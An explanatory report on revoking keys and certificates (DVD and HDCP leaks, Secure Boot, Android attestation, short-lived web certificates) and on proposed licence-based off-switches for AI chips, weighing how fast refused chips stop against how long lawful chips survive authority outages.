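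The revocation worked as its designers intended. Customers updated their players, and the old key did not work on new discs. But it barely slowed the copying. The first discs with the new table were due in shops on 22 May 2007, and about a week earlier the company SlySoft had a program that could copy them. By the end of the month a new key was on the internet. The old key also still worked on discs sold before the change, since nobody could alter them.

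Revoking AI chips has an advantage over revoking film players. A film pirate needs only one working key from any player, because a single copy can be shared with everyone. A smuggler with 10,000 revoked chips has to unlock every one he wants to use, although that may be quick if he finds a method that works on all of them.

### The HDCP master key

Intel developed HDCP, which encrypts the signal between a player and a screen to prevent recording from the cable. HDCP also allows devices to be revoked through a signed list of their identifiers, which discs and broadcasts carry. A player will not send protected films to a screen on the list.

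The keys in the original version of HDCP all come from one secret, a symmetric 40 × 40 table M of large numbers. Each device has a public identifier, a row of 40 ones and zeros with exactly 20 of each. A player with identifier *a* receives the secret numbers M*a*, and a screen with identifier *b* receives M*b*. When connected, the two exchange identifiers. The player computes *b*·(M*a*), the screen computes *a*·(M*b*), and each keeps only the last 56 binary digits. Because M is symmetric, both get the same number, which they use to set up the encryption. An eavesdropper who sees only *a* and *b* cannot calculate it.

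This arithmetic is simple enough for a television to do, but each device's secrets are sums of entries in the table M. In 2001 the cryptographers Scott Crosby, Ian Goldberg and three colleagues warned that an attacker with the secrets of about 40 devices could use those sums to solve for the whole table.

In September 2010 somebody published the table anonymously online, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. Anyone could now compute working secrets for any of the roughly 138 billion valid identifiers (40 choose 20). If the licensing body revoked one forged device, the forger could switch to another identifier, or copy that of a popular television, which the licensing body could not revoke without cutting off innocent owners. The revocation list could no longer separate licensed devices from forged ones. Intel instead threatened legal action against anyone who built devices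 using the table. Later versions of HDCP use standard public-key cryptography and do not depend on the table.

Nvidia's GPUs are safer in this respect because each has its own randomly generated secret, so a thief who extracts a few secrets learns nothing about the others. The keys higher up the chain are still a shared point of failure, as is any root key that designers fix in the silicon.

### Secure Boot and its short list

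Secure Boot, which reached most new PCs with Windows 8 in 2012, comes closer to disabling hardware. When a PC starts, its firmware checks the signature on the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system, and blocks it if the signature isn't approved. The firmware keeps a list of approved keys and another of forbidden keys and programs. Microsoft's keys are on the approved list of nearly every PC, so Microsoft can in effect decide which boot loaders can run, including those for Linux.

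The motherboard stores the forbidden list in a small memory chip, typically with about 32 kilobytes of room for it. In July 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader that most Linux systems use. Blocking the vulnerable copies meant adding three certificates and 150 hashes to the list, which used about 10 kilobytes. Two more incidents of that size would have nearly filled the available space.

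Linux developers and Microsoft then agreed on a more compact method of revocation. Each loader now carries a generation number, which its developers raise after a serious flaw, and the PC stores the lowest generation it will accept. One short entry can therefore revoke all older versions. A chip designer could do the same for firmware, but would have to list smuggled chips individually because their serial numbers follow no such order. A list of 140,000 eight-byte serial numbers would take up about 1.1 megabytes.

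Storage was not the main cause of delay in revocation. In January 2022 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows boot loader but did not revoke the old copies, which still had valid signatures. Later that year, criminals started selling BlackLotus, a program that installed its own old copy of the loader on fully updated PCs and used the flaw to bypass Secure Boot.

Microsoft released a revocation in May 2023 but left it off by default and said it would not enforce it automatically before January 2026. It had good reasons to be cautious. Once a PC has applied the revocation, old installation discs, recovery drives and backups no longer start on it, and reinstalling Windows does not undo the change. A smaller revocation in August 2024 stopped Linux from starting on some PCs that run both Windows and Linux. Microsoft had tried to exclude such PCs, but its test missed some.

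Microsoft could deliver a revocation to hundreds of millions of PCs, but for years it was afraid to turn the revocation on because doing so could stop legitimate users' machines from working. An authority disabling a smuggled chip does not need to protect the chip's holder in the same way, but one that revoked a firmware version or a whole chip model would face Microsoft's problem, because it could also disable chips that belong to lawful owners.

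Microsoft's own certificates from 2011 then reached their expiry dates, two of the main ones in June 2026 and another in October. PC firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks a loader, partly because a PC's clock may be wrong, and Microsoft had told owners that their machines would continue to start and to receive ordinary Windows updates. But PCs that hadn't received the replacement certificates from 2023 would miss later security updates for the start-up process, including new entries on the forbidden list. On those machines, Microsoft lost its power to revoke, but the PCs kept running. An expiry date on an AI chip's licence wouldn't stop the chip either, unless the chip itself enforced it.

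### Leaked Android keys

Android phones offer the closest parallel to Nvidia's system. Since Android 7, released in 2016, a phone has been able to sign a statement about its own condition, including whether the owner has unlocked it to install different system software. Banks use these statements, usually through a Google service called Play Integrity, to decide whether to let their apps run. Google publishes a list of the attestation certificates it has revoked or suspended, with a reason such as "key compromise" or "software flaw".

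Some people who modify their phones sign false statements with attestation keys leaked from other phones so that they can keep using their banking apps. When Google finds a leaked key, it adds the key to its revocation list. The modified phone still makes calls and browses the web, but apps that require attestation may refuse to run until the owner finds another leaked key. Enthusiasts trade these keys online, so revoking and replacing them has become routine. In May 2025 Google made leaked keys more important by having Play Integrity rely on hardware attestation for its ordinary verdicts on phones with Android 13 or later.

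Revocation also affected phones that had not been compromised. To prevent apps from using attestation keys to track individuals, manufacturers put the same key into batches of around 100,000 phones. If the key leaked from one phone, Google could either tolerate forged attestations or reject every phone in the batch. Google has since moved to remote provisioning, which was optional in Android 12 and mandatory for phones launched with Android 13. Each phone now proves its identity to Google's server with its own key and receives short-lived attestation certificates. Google can cut off a single phone by not renewing its certificates.

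Nvidia avoided the batch problem from the start by giving each GPU its own identity, though this reduces the owner's privacy somewhat. But Nvidia could still face a choice like Google's. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from confidential-computing hardware. A manufacturer that learns which key has leaked can revoke it, so that forged reports fail the next check, but it cannot retrieve data that customers have already sent to a machine posing as genuine. If the weakness is in the software, the manufacturer can issue a fix, replace the keys and revoke the old version.

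If the weakness is in the silicon, every chip of that model is suspect. Nvidia's certificate chain includes a certificate for each model, and revoking it would make all those chips fail attestation, including the ones owned by honest cloud companies. If Nvidia didn't revoke it, chips whose keys a thief may have copied would still pass.

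## Can a chip be stopped by refusing to renew its licence?

In the 2011 ImperialViolet post that described his proxy test, Langley also argued that CAs should replace revocation with certificates that last only a few days. The bank's server would download each new certificate automatically, and the thief in the café would have no revocation check to block. A six-hour failure at the CA would cause no problems, but one lasting days would take websites offline.

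An expiring licence would likewise stop an AI chip even if the holder blocked every message. But the chip would keep running until it had used up its current allowance. The authority could shorten that time, but lawful chips would then be less able to keep running through an outage. The most secure version of the hardware has been proposed but not built.

### Short-lived certificates

Langley's idea took almost 15 years to reach ordinary websites. On 15 January 2026 Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, available to everyone. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) contrasts this with the 90 days that a stolen key could otherwise remain useful. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make the short-lived certificates the default, because many website owners have not fully automated their renewals. In July 2026 the vast majority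 of its certificates still lasted 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

The rest of the industry is also shortening certificate lifetimes, but more slowly. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, originally allowed certificates to last 60 months. In April 2025 it voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five CAs voted in favour and five abstained, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supported the change. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt has offered 45-day certificates as an option since May 2026, and will make them the default on 16 February 2028, before the 47-day limit takes effect, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

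The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) makes an argument about certificate expiry that also applies to chips. Revocation takes effect only if several parties act, and any of them may fail to. But a browser needs only the certificate and a clock to enforce an expiry date, and the ballot calls this enforcement "incredibly reliable".

Forty-seven days is still much longer than Langley's "few days". A thief who copied the bank's key just after a renewal could use it for almost seven weeks.

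### How the embedded off-switch works

A chip can't safely rely on a clock in the same way, because a smuggler could set the clock back. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the 2025 design in which thousands of small security blocks check for a licence, gets around this by counting work instead of time. Each block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, and the block prevents the logic it controls from working.
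2. The block generates a nonce, here a 128-bit random number, and the chip sends it to the authority, probably through the owner's network.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the designers have fixed in its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
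5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it lets through.
6. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its logic until another valid licence arrives.

A block has to control logic that the chip needs, such as part of an adder or a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. If even a few such parts stop working, the chip's results are wrong.

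The holder can still block every message, but the chip would then receive no new licence and would stop working when its current one expired. Replaying an old licence would not help either, because a new nonce would have to match an old one. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of such a match would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

The blocks would take up very little of the chip. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate, a whole block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

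Petrie wants thousands of blocks because the holder can attack the chip physically. A brief disturbance in the voltage can sometimes make a circuit skip a check, but this is unreliable even against one circuit, and here it would have to work on thousands. An attacker could also try to rewire the blocks with a focused ion beam, a tool for editing circuits. Most of these tools are too coarse for the smallest features of current AI chips, and each chip would need thousands of precise edits. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation, in which a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one success.

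That argument assumes the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time. A design flaw shared by all the blocks would let him defeat them together, and a route through the chip that no block controls would let him bypass them. Petrie proposes auditing the layout and putting several kinds of block in each chip. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, which the authority also holds, and each nonce specifies 50 that the licence must contain. A hundred licences would reveal at most 5,000 bits, so an attacker who had recorded them all would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That is 2²⁵ possibilities, or about 34 million, which would take roughly a year to try at one guess per second. These blocks would need monthly licences to avoid revealing the bits too quickly, so if the other kinds had been defeated, the chip could run for a month after a refusal.

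Using thousands of blocks also adds thousands of parts that can break. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a failure that year, or about 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Petrie expects designers to manage this risk as they do for a chip's many other components. They could also let the chip work around a dead block, but this would make the chip easier to unlock.

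### Knowing which chip to refuse

A nonce is a random number, so the authority cannot tell from it which chip generated it. Suppose a smuggler pays a company with 10,000 registered chips to submit requests from 500 of his own chips. The authority could not distinguish these requests from the company's. It could limit the number of licences per company, but the company could get around the limit by leaving some of its own chips idle, or by claiming that some had restarted and needed new licences.

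Another version of the block closes this gap by using a nonce made of a permanent ID and a counter. The block accepts a licence only for its own nonce, so the smuggler can't disguise the ID, and the authority can refuse to license that chip. The ID doesn't have to be secret, so the smuggler has no secret to extract. The counter needs permanent memory, about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years.

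The authority also has to find out that a chip is in the wrong hands. A smuggler who applied through a front company would keep getting licences until an inspector went to look for the chips.

Some lawful owners might not want their chips to send nonces. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes of random numbers at every renewal (10,000 × 16 bytes). A security team can't distinguish random numbers from encrypted secrets, and data centres that keep their machines off the internet do so to prevent such leaks. Petrie acknowledges the concern, though he estimates the amount at only about 10 kilobytes.

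### Licences in firmware

In an earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed putting the licence check into the firmware of existing chips, which requires no new circuits. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored licence with the right ID, a valid signature and a higher number than any it has used before. It records the number, adds the cycles to a meter, and halts the chip if the meter runs out.

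His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A GPU running at 1.7 gigahertz would use them up in just under seven days.

The licence number replaces the nonce, so an owner can obtain several licences in advance. This is convenient for an isolated data centre, but it also lets an owner who expects a refusal stockpile licences. A chip with ten unused seven-day licences could run for 70 days. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the authority require an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

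Memory is another difficulty. To stop an owner from reusing licences, the chip has to record them somewhere he can't alter, such as in fuses that it can blow but not restore. Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses over five years would allow one licence every 18 days, so the authority could not make licences much shorter than that.

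The main advantage of firmware is speed. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a robust version would take about six months to develop and could reach both new chips and some already sold within a year. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features. But the owner of a chip already in use has to install the update, and a smuggler wouldn't. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips, which would work only on owners who want those things. The firmware check is also easier to attack physically, because an attacker has to defeat only a few components instead of thousands.

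### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

The think tank RAND described the general scheme, offline licensing, in January 2024. According to Ansari, RAND's version cuts a GPU without a valid licence to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that was refused renewal would then have roughly the power of 1,000, too little for frontier training but enough for the owner to retrieve his data and find out what went wrong.

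Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) have since tested ways to slow a GPU in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, though only in a simulation of an Nvidia A100 running parts of language models. Cutting a single resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. But no single cut slowed every task. Shrinking the cache (the fast memory close to the processor) greatly slowed reading a prompt but barely affected writing an answer, while slowing the cache did the reverse. A cluster of 100,000 chips refused renewal would also still have the computing power of 20,000 after an 80% reduction, so an authority that wanted RAND's 1% would have to combine several methods or use a cruder one.

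Businesses already accept commercial licences of this kind. Intel has sold licences that unlock extra functions in its processors, which O'Gara and colleagues give as a precedent. Nvidia requires a licence for its virtual GPU software, which shares a GPU among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server when it starts. Without one, programs that use the GPU for computation slow down, and after 24 hours they stop working, according to Nvidia's documentation. Owners of isolated machines can install a licence file instead. However, software enforces these limits, so a smuggler can avoid them by running his GPUs without Nvidia's virtualisation software.

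### Exposure window and outage tolerance

The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can stop a chip. It also determines the outage tolerance, the longest time the authority can be unreachable before lawful chips stop.

Suppose a full allowance lasts for a time L at normal speed, and a chip tops it up whenever it has R left. At worst, the authority's servers fail just before a renewal, when a lawful chip has only R left, so the outage tolerance is R. The exposure window is L, because the authority may decide to disable a chip just after it has renewed its full allowance. The exposure window is therefore always longer than the outage tolerance, and the difference, L − R, is the time between renewals.

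A chip with a seven-day allowance that renews every two days, for example, always has at least five days left. Lawful chips can therefore survive a five-day outage, and a refused chip can run for between five and seven days. If the chip renewed every hour, it could survive an outage of six days and 23 hours. More frequent renewals bring the longest outage a lawful chip can survive closer to the longest time a refused chip can run, but can't push it past that limit. They also require the authority to sign many more licences.

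| Certificate or licence | Time between renewals | Outage tolerance | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day web certificate | 60 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| 160-hour web certificate | 107 hours | 53 hours | 160 hours |
| 30-day chip licence | 2 days | 28 days | 30 days |
| 7-day chip licence | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| 12-hour chip licence | 2 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |

The figures for web certificates are based on the assumptions that the server renews two-thirds of the way through its certificate's lifetime, as Let's Encrypt suggests for its 45-day certificates, and that browsers ignore revocation.

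A 30-day licence would work well enough against smuggling, and lawful owners could keep using their chips through almost any failure at the authority. But it would be far too slow to stop a training run. Even a seven-day licence covers about 8% of a 90-day run, so a developer who was refused renewal in the final week could still finish. A 12-hour licence would prevent that, but a half-day failure at the authority would stop every lawful chip that depended on it.

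Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection or send licences by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also proposes physical delivery for chips that are never online. Each licence then has to last longer than the time between deliveries.

The authority could give different owners licences of different lengths, say a month for a university and a day for a newly founded company in a country known for smuggling. This would help with diverted chips but not much with frontier training, because the developers with the largest clusters would lose most in an outage and would press hardest for long licences. Issuing long licences in quiet times and shorter ones in a crisis wouldn't work either, because chips that had just received a 30-day licence would keep it, and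 the change would take up to a month to have its full effect.

### When the simple sums go wrong

These calculations depend on how the design treats unused allowance. In Petrie's embedded version, each licence adds to whatever allowance is left. If the chip received seven more days every two days, it would gain five days at each renewal and have about 50 days left after ten renewals. To prevent this, the designers would have to cap the allowance, or the authority would have to add only what the chip had used.

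Both of Petrie's designs discard a chip's unused allowance when it is switched off. This is very useful against theft, because a thief has to unplug a chip to take it away. With an embedded off-switch, the stolen chip would have no allowance left, though with the firmware version the thief could still use any licences stored on it. But discarding the allowance also hurts lawful owners. If a data centre lost power while the authority was unreachable, its chips could not restart, even if they had had five days left. Operators of large clusters also restart machines for repairs and updates, and each restarted chip would need a new licence straight away, so it could not tolerate any outage at the authority.

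An allowance counted in operations lasts longer on a chip that does less work. At a tenth of its normal speed, a chip would take 70 days to use up a seven-day allowance. The exposure window therefore has no fixed limit in days, although the chip can still do only a limited amount of work. Someone training a large model gains almost nothing by slowing down, since the run needs a certain number of operations however long it takes. But someone who already has a dangerous model and wants to use it only occasionally could make the allowance last for months. Lawful owners could also stretch their allowance this way to get through a long outage.

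Counting clock cycles reduces this problem, because the cycles add up even while the chip is waiting for work. Petrie chose them for the firmware design partly because they track time most closely. But an owner who can lower the clock speed can still make the allowance last longer. Only a licence that expires at a fixed time would remove the problem completely, which would require a clock that the chip's owner couldn't stop or reset. O'Gara and colleagues list secure clocks and power sources among the components that need more research.

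### How close the designs are to working

No chip on sale has Petrie's embedded blocks, and Ansari knew of no working prototype in April 2026. He was more optimistic about licensing that builds on the security hardware already in chips, and thought this approach needed engineering work but no fundamental research. He also quotes a more sceptical group of researchers, who called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". *WADJET* (November 2026) reports experiments with a related idea, in which an accelerator runs only authorised jobs. The experiments used a small reprogrammable chip, not a data-centre GPU, and the design authorises individual jobs instead of issuing licences that expire.

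A working prototype would not be enough to show that the scheme is secure, because Petrie's security argument depends on how the blocks fit into a particular chip. The chipmaker would have to place thousands of blocks among its most valuable circuits, where they could complicate the layout, and let outsiders check that no route bypassed them. A foreign government would also want to know that the manufactured chips matched the design, and Petrie suggests taking a sample of them apart to check.

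New chips would then have to replace old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip required a licence from a certain date, older chips would provide only about 6% of the total after 40 months. But the older chips would keep their computing power until they wore out or their owners scrapped them. A group with enough of them to train a dangerous model on that date could still train it 40 months later, and smugglers would probably pay more for chips that never needed a licence.

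## What happens when permission is withheld by mistake?

A chip stops working when its licence runs out, whether the authority refused to renew it or failed to. Similar failures have already cut off phones, websites and video players, mostly through human error rather than attacks. Each failure affected every device that relied on the same certificate or server.

A licence lasting about a week would keep lawful AI chips running through most server failures, but it would only delay the effects of a mistake in something all the chips share. Slowing chips for a while before stopping them would give the authority more time to fix such a mistake, and would help a determined holder less than a longer licence would.

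### Certificates that nobody renewed

The British mobile network O2 lost its data services at 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, according to Ofcom, the UK's telecoms regulator. A certificate had expired in Ericsson software that manages phones' data connections. Ericsson said the fault affected customers in several countries who used two particular versions of the software (Computing, *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage*, 2018). *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reports that the outage lasted nearly 24 hours and affected 25 million O2 customers. ITPro's *O2 outage* gives 32 million, which probably includes customers of companies that use O2's network, such as Tesco Mobile and giffgaff.

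bit-tech's *Ericsson certificate expiry downs mobile data networks* reports that engineers needed most of the day to find the cause. It also relays engineers' reports that the expired certificate blocked remote administration, so someone had to visit each affected system to upgrade it. If so, the fault also disabled the usual way to repair it.

*Computing* reported that the outage affected some NHS trusts and Transport for London's timetable service. Their staff could hardly have prevented it, because the certificate belonged to a supplier of their phone company.

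Mozilla made the same mistake with Firefox. It signs the browser's add-ons, such as ad blockers and password managers, and on 4 May 2019 an intermediate certificate behind those signatures expired. Firefox began switching off nearly all of its users' add-ons. Mozilla needed its root key to make a new certificate, but it keeps that key offline for safety, so an engineer had to travel to where it was stored. Within about 12 hours Mozilla was sending out a fix through a system built for running experiments on users' browsers. People who had turned that system off had to wait longer, for a new version of Firefox.

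Firefox checks add-ons only about once a day, at different times for different users, which limited the damage. Before Mozilla had a proper repair, it could tell the browsers that had not yet run the check to skip it.

On 9 March 2025, phone apps stopped working with Google's second-generation Chromecast, which plays video from a phone on a television. The apps check a chain of certificates to make sure that a Chromecast is genuine, and an intermediate certificate in that chain had expired after ten years. The devices still worked, but they could no longer pass the check. Google began sending out a fix about four days later. By then, some owners had reset their Chromecasts to try to repair them, which made things worse because a reset device had to pass the same check before its owner could set it up again.

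Nvidia's GPUs also depend on a chain of shared certificates for attestation. If the certificate for a GPU model had an expiry date that somebody overlooked, every chip of that model would fail attestation on the same day, although the chips would still compute.

Large companies may still be failing to renew certificates on time. When Outlook users could not connect to Microsoft 365 on 31 August 2026, the error messages indicated an expired certificate, according to Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026). Microsoft had confirmed an outage, but not that an expired certificate caused it.

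### Slow servers and wrong answers

A status server can fail without warning, whereas an expiry date is known in advance. When someone opens an app on a Mac, the computer may check with Apple's OCSP server that the developer's certificate is still valid. The check soft-fails, so the app opens normally if the Mac is offline. But on 12 November 2020, Apple's server accepted connections and then responded very slowly. Apps took minutes to open or appeared to freeze until Apple fixed the server later that day. Users found that disconnecting from the internet got their apps working again. Soft-fail didn't prevent the delays because the Macs could still connect to the server and waited too long for a response before timing out.

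A mistaken revocation can keep causing failures after the CA corrects it. On 13 October 2016, the CA GlobalSign was reorganizing the links between its root certificates and revoked one of those links. Its OCSP system wrongly applied the revocation to intermediate certificates as well, and browsers began rejecting valid websites, including Wikipedia. GlobalSign corrected its records the same day, but browsers and content delivery networks had already stored the "revoked" answers. Those answers stayed valid for up to four days, and GlobalSign could not recall them.

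A program that checks an Nvidia GPU can avoid relying on an outdated answer by sending a fresh nonce, because it then rejects stored answers. An isolated site that uses Trust Outpost, Nvidia's on-premises copy of the records, does not have that protection. If Nvidia revoked a good GPU by mistake and the error got into the copy, the site would keep rejecting the GPU until somebody updated the copy.

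Some revocations follow the rules but still affect people who have done nothing wrong. In October 2026 an outsider noticed that certificates from GoDaddy did not match the company's published policies. The mismatch was in policy identifiers and links to policy documents, according to *GoDaddy*, the company's incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla. No key had leaked. GoDaddy corrected the documents, but industry rules still required it to revoke the certificates it had already issued.

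*403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) gives a final count of 403,643 certificates. GoDaddy revoked 378,067 of them, and the rest had already expired. The customers included government, financial and medical organisations. *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (GBC, 2026) reported that some of Gibraltar's government websites became inaccessible or showed security warnings, and that officials had to tell the public there had been no breach. GoDaddy could issue a replacement quickly, but the old certificate stayed in use until someone installed the new one on the server.

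### The halt of May 2026

The best recent test of short certificate lifetimes came at 18:37 UTC on 8 May 2026, when Let's Encrypt deliberately stopped issuing certificates. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) explains that it had learned that some of the intermediate certificates linking its new root keys to its old ones lacked a field that industry policy had required since June 2025. It switched back to an older root key and resumed issuance at 21:03, two hours and 26 minutes after stopping, according to the status updates in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt Outage History*.

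Websites' existing certificates remained valid, but some were at risk of expiring before their owners could renew them. A server that renews a 160-hour certificate two-thirds of the way through its lifetime can tolerate an outage of about 53 hours. The digital-rights group EFF, which develops the widely used renewal program Certbot, says the program renews certificates lasting less than ten days halfway through their lifetime. For a 160-hour certificate, that leaves 80 hours.

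mySites.guru's *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next* (2026), from a company that monitors websites, warns that six-day certificates have only "hours" to spare. But it also puts their renewals about two and a half days apart, which would leave roughly 100 hours. On any of these figures, the halt used up less than 5% of the margin. A six-day certificate would have expired only if its server was already long overdue for renewal.

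The halt did more harm to people who needed a new certificate. mySites.guru reported that DigitalOcean, a cloud company, could not create certificates for some customers' services, and that some attempts to create or restore databases got stuck. According to MongoDB's *LetsEncrypt API Outage causing Delayed Cluster Modifications* (2025), the database company used Google's CA where it could during a longer outage in July 2025. But its backup restores, which companies usually need because something else has already gone wrong, depended on Let's Encrypt and were blocked.

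The July 2025 outage was also a harder test of the CA. Let's Encrypt was upgrading four servers that translate internet names into addresses. A faulty script made each upgraded server pass queries to another server in the group, so after the last upgrade none of them could look up outside names. According to Let's Encrypt's *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025), repair took hours because the failure also affected the monitoring and debugging tools. Engineers first resumed issuing certificates by manually entering some addresses on the machines, then found the faulty setting late that night.

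Two of the other interruptions in the table come from Let's Encrypt's *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025) and IsDown's *API Degraded Performance* (2026).

| Start of interruption | Cause | Service | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | Faulty server upgrade | Stopped, then partly restored after about 2.5 hours | 7 hours 47 minutes |
| 16 December 2025 | Network setting applied wrongly | Stopped | 45 minutes |
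| 8 May 2026 | Deliberate halt over a missing field | Stopped | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 3 June 2026 | Not given | Degraded | About 34 hours |
| 18 June 2026 | Network fault between data centres | Degraded, with some requests failing | About 13 hours |

An AI chip with a seven-day licence that it renews every two days would have kept running through all of these incidents. A chip with a 12-hour licence, renewed every two hours, would have kept running through the July 2025 outage with about two hours to spare. Whether it kept running in June 2026 would have depended on whether its repeated requests got through. Let's Encrypt has been issuing certificates on a huge scale for a decade, so a new licensing authority would probably have more trouble at first.

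An authority that suspected a serious fault in its own licences, or the theft of its signing key, might also have to deliberately stop signing until it understood what had happened. The outage tolerance therefore has to cover the time needed for the investigation as well as the repair.

### The same mistakes with a million AI chips

Suppose a country has a million AI chips, all with seven-day licences that they renew every two days. Hospitals use some to read scans, banks use some to detect fraud, and the armed forces use others to analyse radar or satellite images.

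If the authority's servers fail, chips that are already running keep working for the first five days. If renewals are spread evenly, the chips then stop gradually over the next two days, and half have stopped after six days. This is much better than the O2 outage, where the service failed as soon as the certificate expired.

An expired certificate for the authority's signing key would have the same effect if the chips checked the certificate only when they received a new licence. The authority would have five days to fix the problem. But if the chips checked the certificate continuously, they would all stop at once, however much allowance they had left.

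Operators could also make things worse by restarting a machine to fix failed renewals. In Petrie's designs, a restart wipes out the unused allowance, so a chip that had still been working would be unable to start. Chromecast owners who reset their devices had a similar problem.

A mistaken refusal would be harder to notice, because the authority's servers would be working normally. For example, an official might enter the wrong range of serial numbers and accidentally refuse permission to 1,000 of a cloud company's chips. If the authority told the company straight away, the company would have at least five days to appeal before any chip stopped. Otherwise, the first sign might be a failed renewal recorded in a log that nobody reads.

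A mistaken stop command gives no such warning. If the chips disabled themselves permanently, as they might in a design meant to catch careless smugglers, the authority could not undo the mistake. Replacing 1,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 million.

The harm would depend on what people could do without the chips. Radiologists can read scans themselves, though more slowly. A bank whose fraud detector had stopped would have to either let payments through unchecked or block them, the same choice browser makers face between soft-fail and hard-fail. Armed forces would be in the worst position, because they may need the chips most when an enemy has cut their communications. They would presumably demand very long licences or chips that need none.

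Exempting hospitals and banks would be difficult. Many of them rent computing from a cloud company, which may use the same chip for a hospital in the morning and an AI developer in the afternoon. The authority sees only the chip, not who is using it. A hospital may not know which chips it depends on either, just as the NHS trusts probably did not know about Ericsson's certificate.

### Longer licences, couriers and staggered renewal

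The simplest remedy is a longer licence, though it also gives more time to a holder who is refused renewal. The interruptions at Let's Encrypt suggest that licences need not last a month to cover ordinary server failures. Repairs may take several days if they involve finding an unknown cause, visiting machines or correcting a mistaken refusal, so it seems reasonable for chips that run important services to keep working for at least five days without renewal. Those chips could not then use 12-hour licences, so an authority could not quickly stop a dangerous training run on them by withholding renewal.

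If a data centre lost its connection, couriers could take its chips' nonces to the authority and bring the licences back. With Petrie's embedded design, the nonces for 10,000 chips would come to 1.6 gigabytes per renewal, which fits on a memory stick. Using couriers would give a determined holder no extra advantage in an emergency, because each licence would still work only for its own nonce. But couriers would not help if the authority could not sign licences.

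An owner could keep spare licences in a safe in case permission is withheld by mistake. Petrie's firmware design allows this, and it would suit a hospital. But 30 days of spare licences add 30 days to the exposure window, because a corrupt employee could sell them together with the chips.

Staggered renewal weakens enforcement less. If chips renew at different times, an outage does not stop them all together, and the authority can notice the first failures while most chips are still running. A holder who is refused renewal gains no time on any single chip. The holder's cluster would stop over two days instead of all at once, but a large training run would probably fail well before the last chip stopped.

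Staggering renewals also helps after an outage. After the May 2026 halt, Let's Encrypt told renewal programs when to renew so that the affected websites would not all renew at once, according to Encryption Consulting, a company that advises on certificates. The surge could be far larger with Petrie's embedded design, because every block needs its own licence. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 10 billion licences per renewal. Spread over two days, that is about 58,000 signatures a second, but it would be 2.8 million a second if every chip requested its licences within the first hour after an outage. The authority could avoid a second breakdown by first serving the chips with the least allowance left.

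But staggering can't help if one faulty firmware update makes every chip reject valid licences, or if every chip checks the same expired certificate. The authority could install updates on a few thousand chips first, and it could use several signing certificates that expire in different months. It would also need a way to repair chips that have no valid licence, or it might have to send people to every data centre, as Ericsson's customers reportedly did. A determined holder would study that repair route, because it would require a chip to accept instructions without a valid licence.

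### Slowing chips before stopping them

If an unlicensed chip slowed to 1% of its normal performance, as in RAND's scheme, a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years. But for many urgent services, the same slowdown would be not much better than a complete shutdown. A scan that normally takes ten seconds to analyse would take 17 minutes, and a fraud check that takes a tenth of a second would take ten seconds, by which time the payment might have timed out.

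A milder cut would keep more of them going. At 20% of normal speed, the scan would take 50 seconds and the fraud check half a second. A hospital whose chips were normally busy 15% of the time could still handle every scan. If they were normally busy 60% of the time, it could handle only a third of the scans and would have to decide which patients came first. However, a developer who had been refused permission could also finish the 90-day run in 450 days, or sooner with more chips.

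The authority could combine the two. When its licence ran out, a chip would run at 20% for a week and then drop to 1%. The table compares this with doubling the length of the licence, assuming renewal every two days and ignoring the small amount of work a chip can do at 1%.

| Design | Full speed during an outage | Time before the chip stops or drops to 1% | Most work a refused chip can do |
|---|---|---|---|
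| 7-day licence | At least 5 days | At least 5 days | 7 days' worth |
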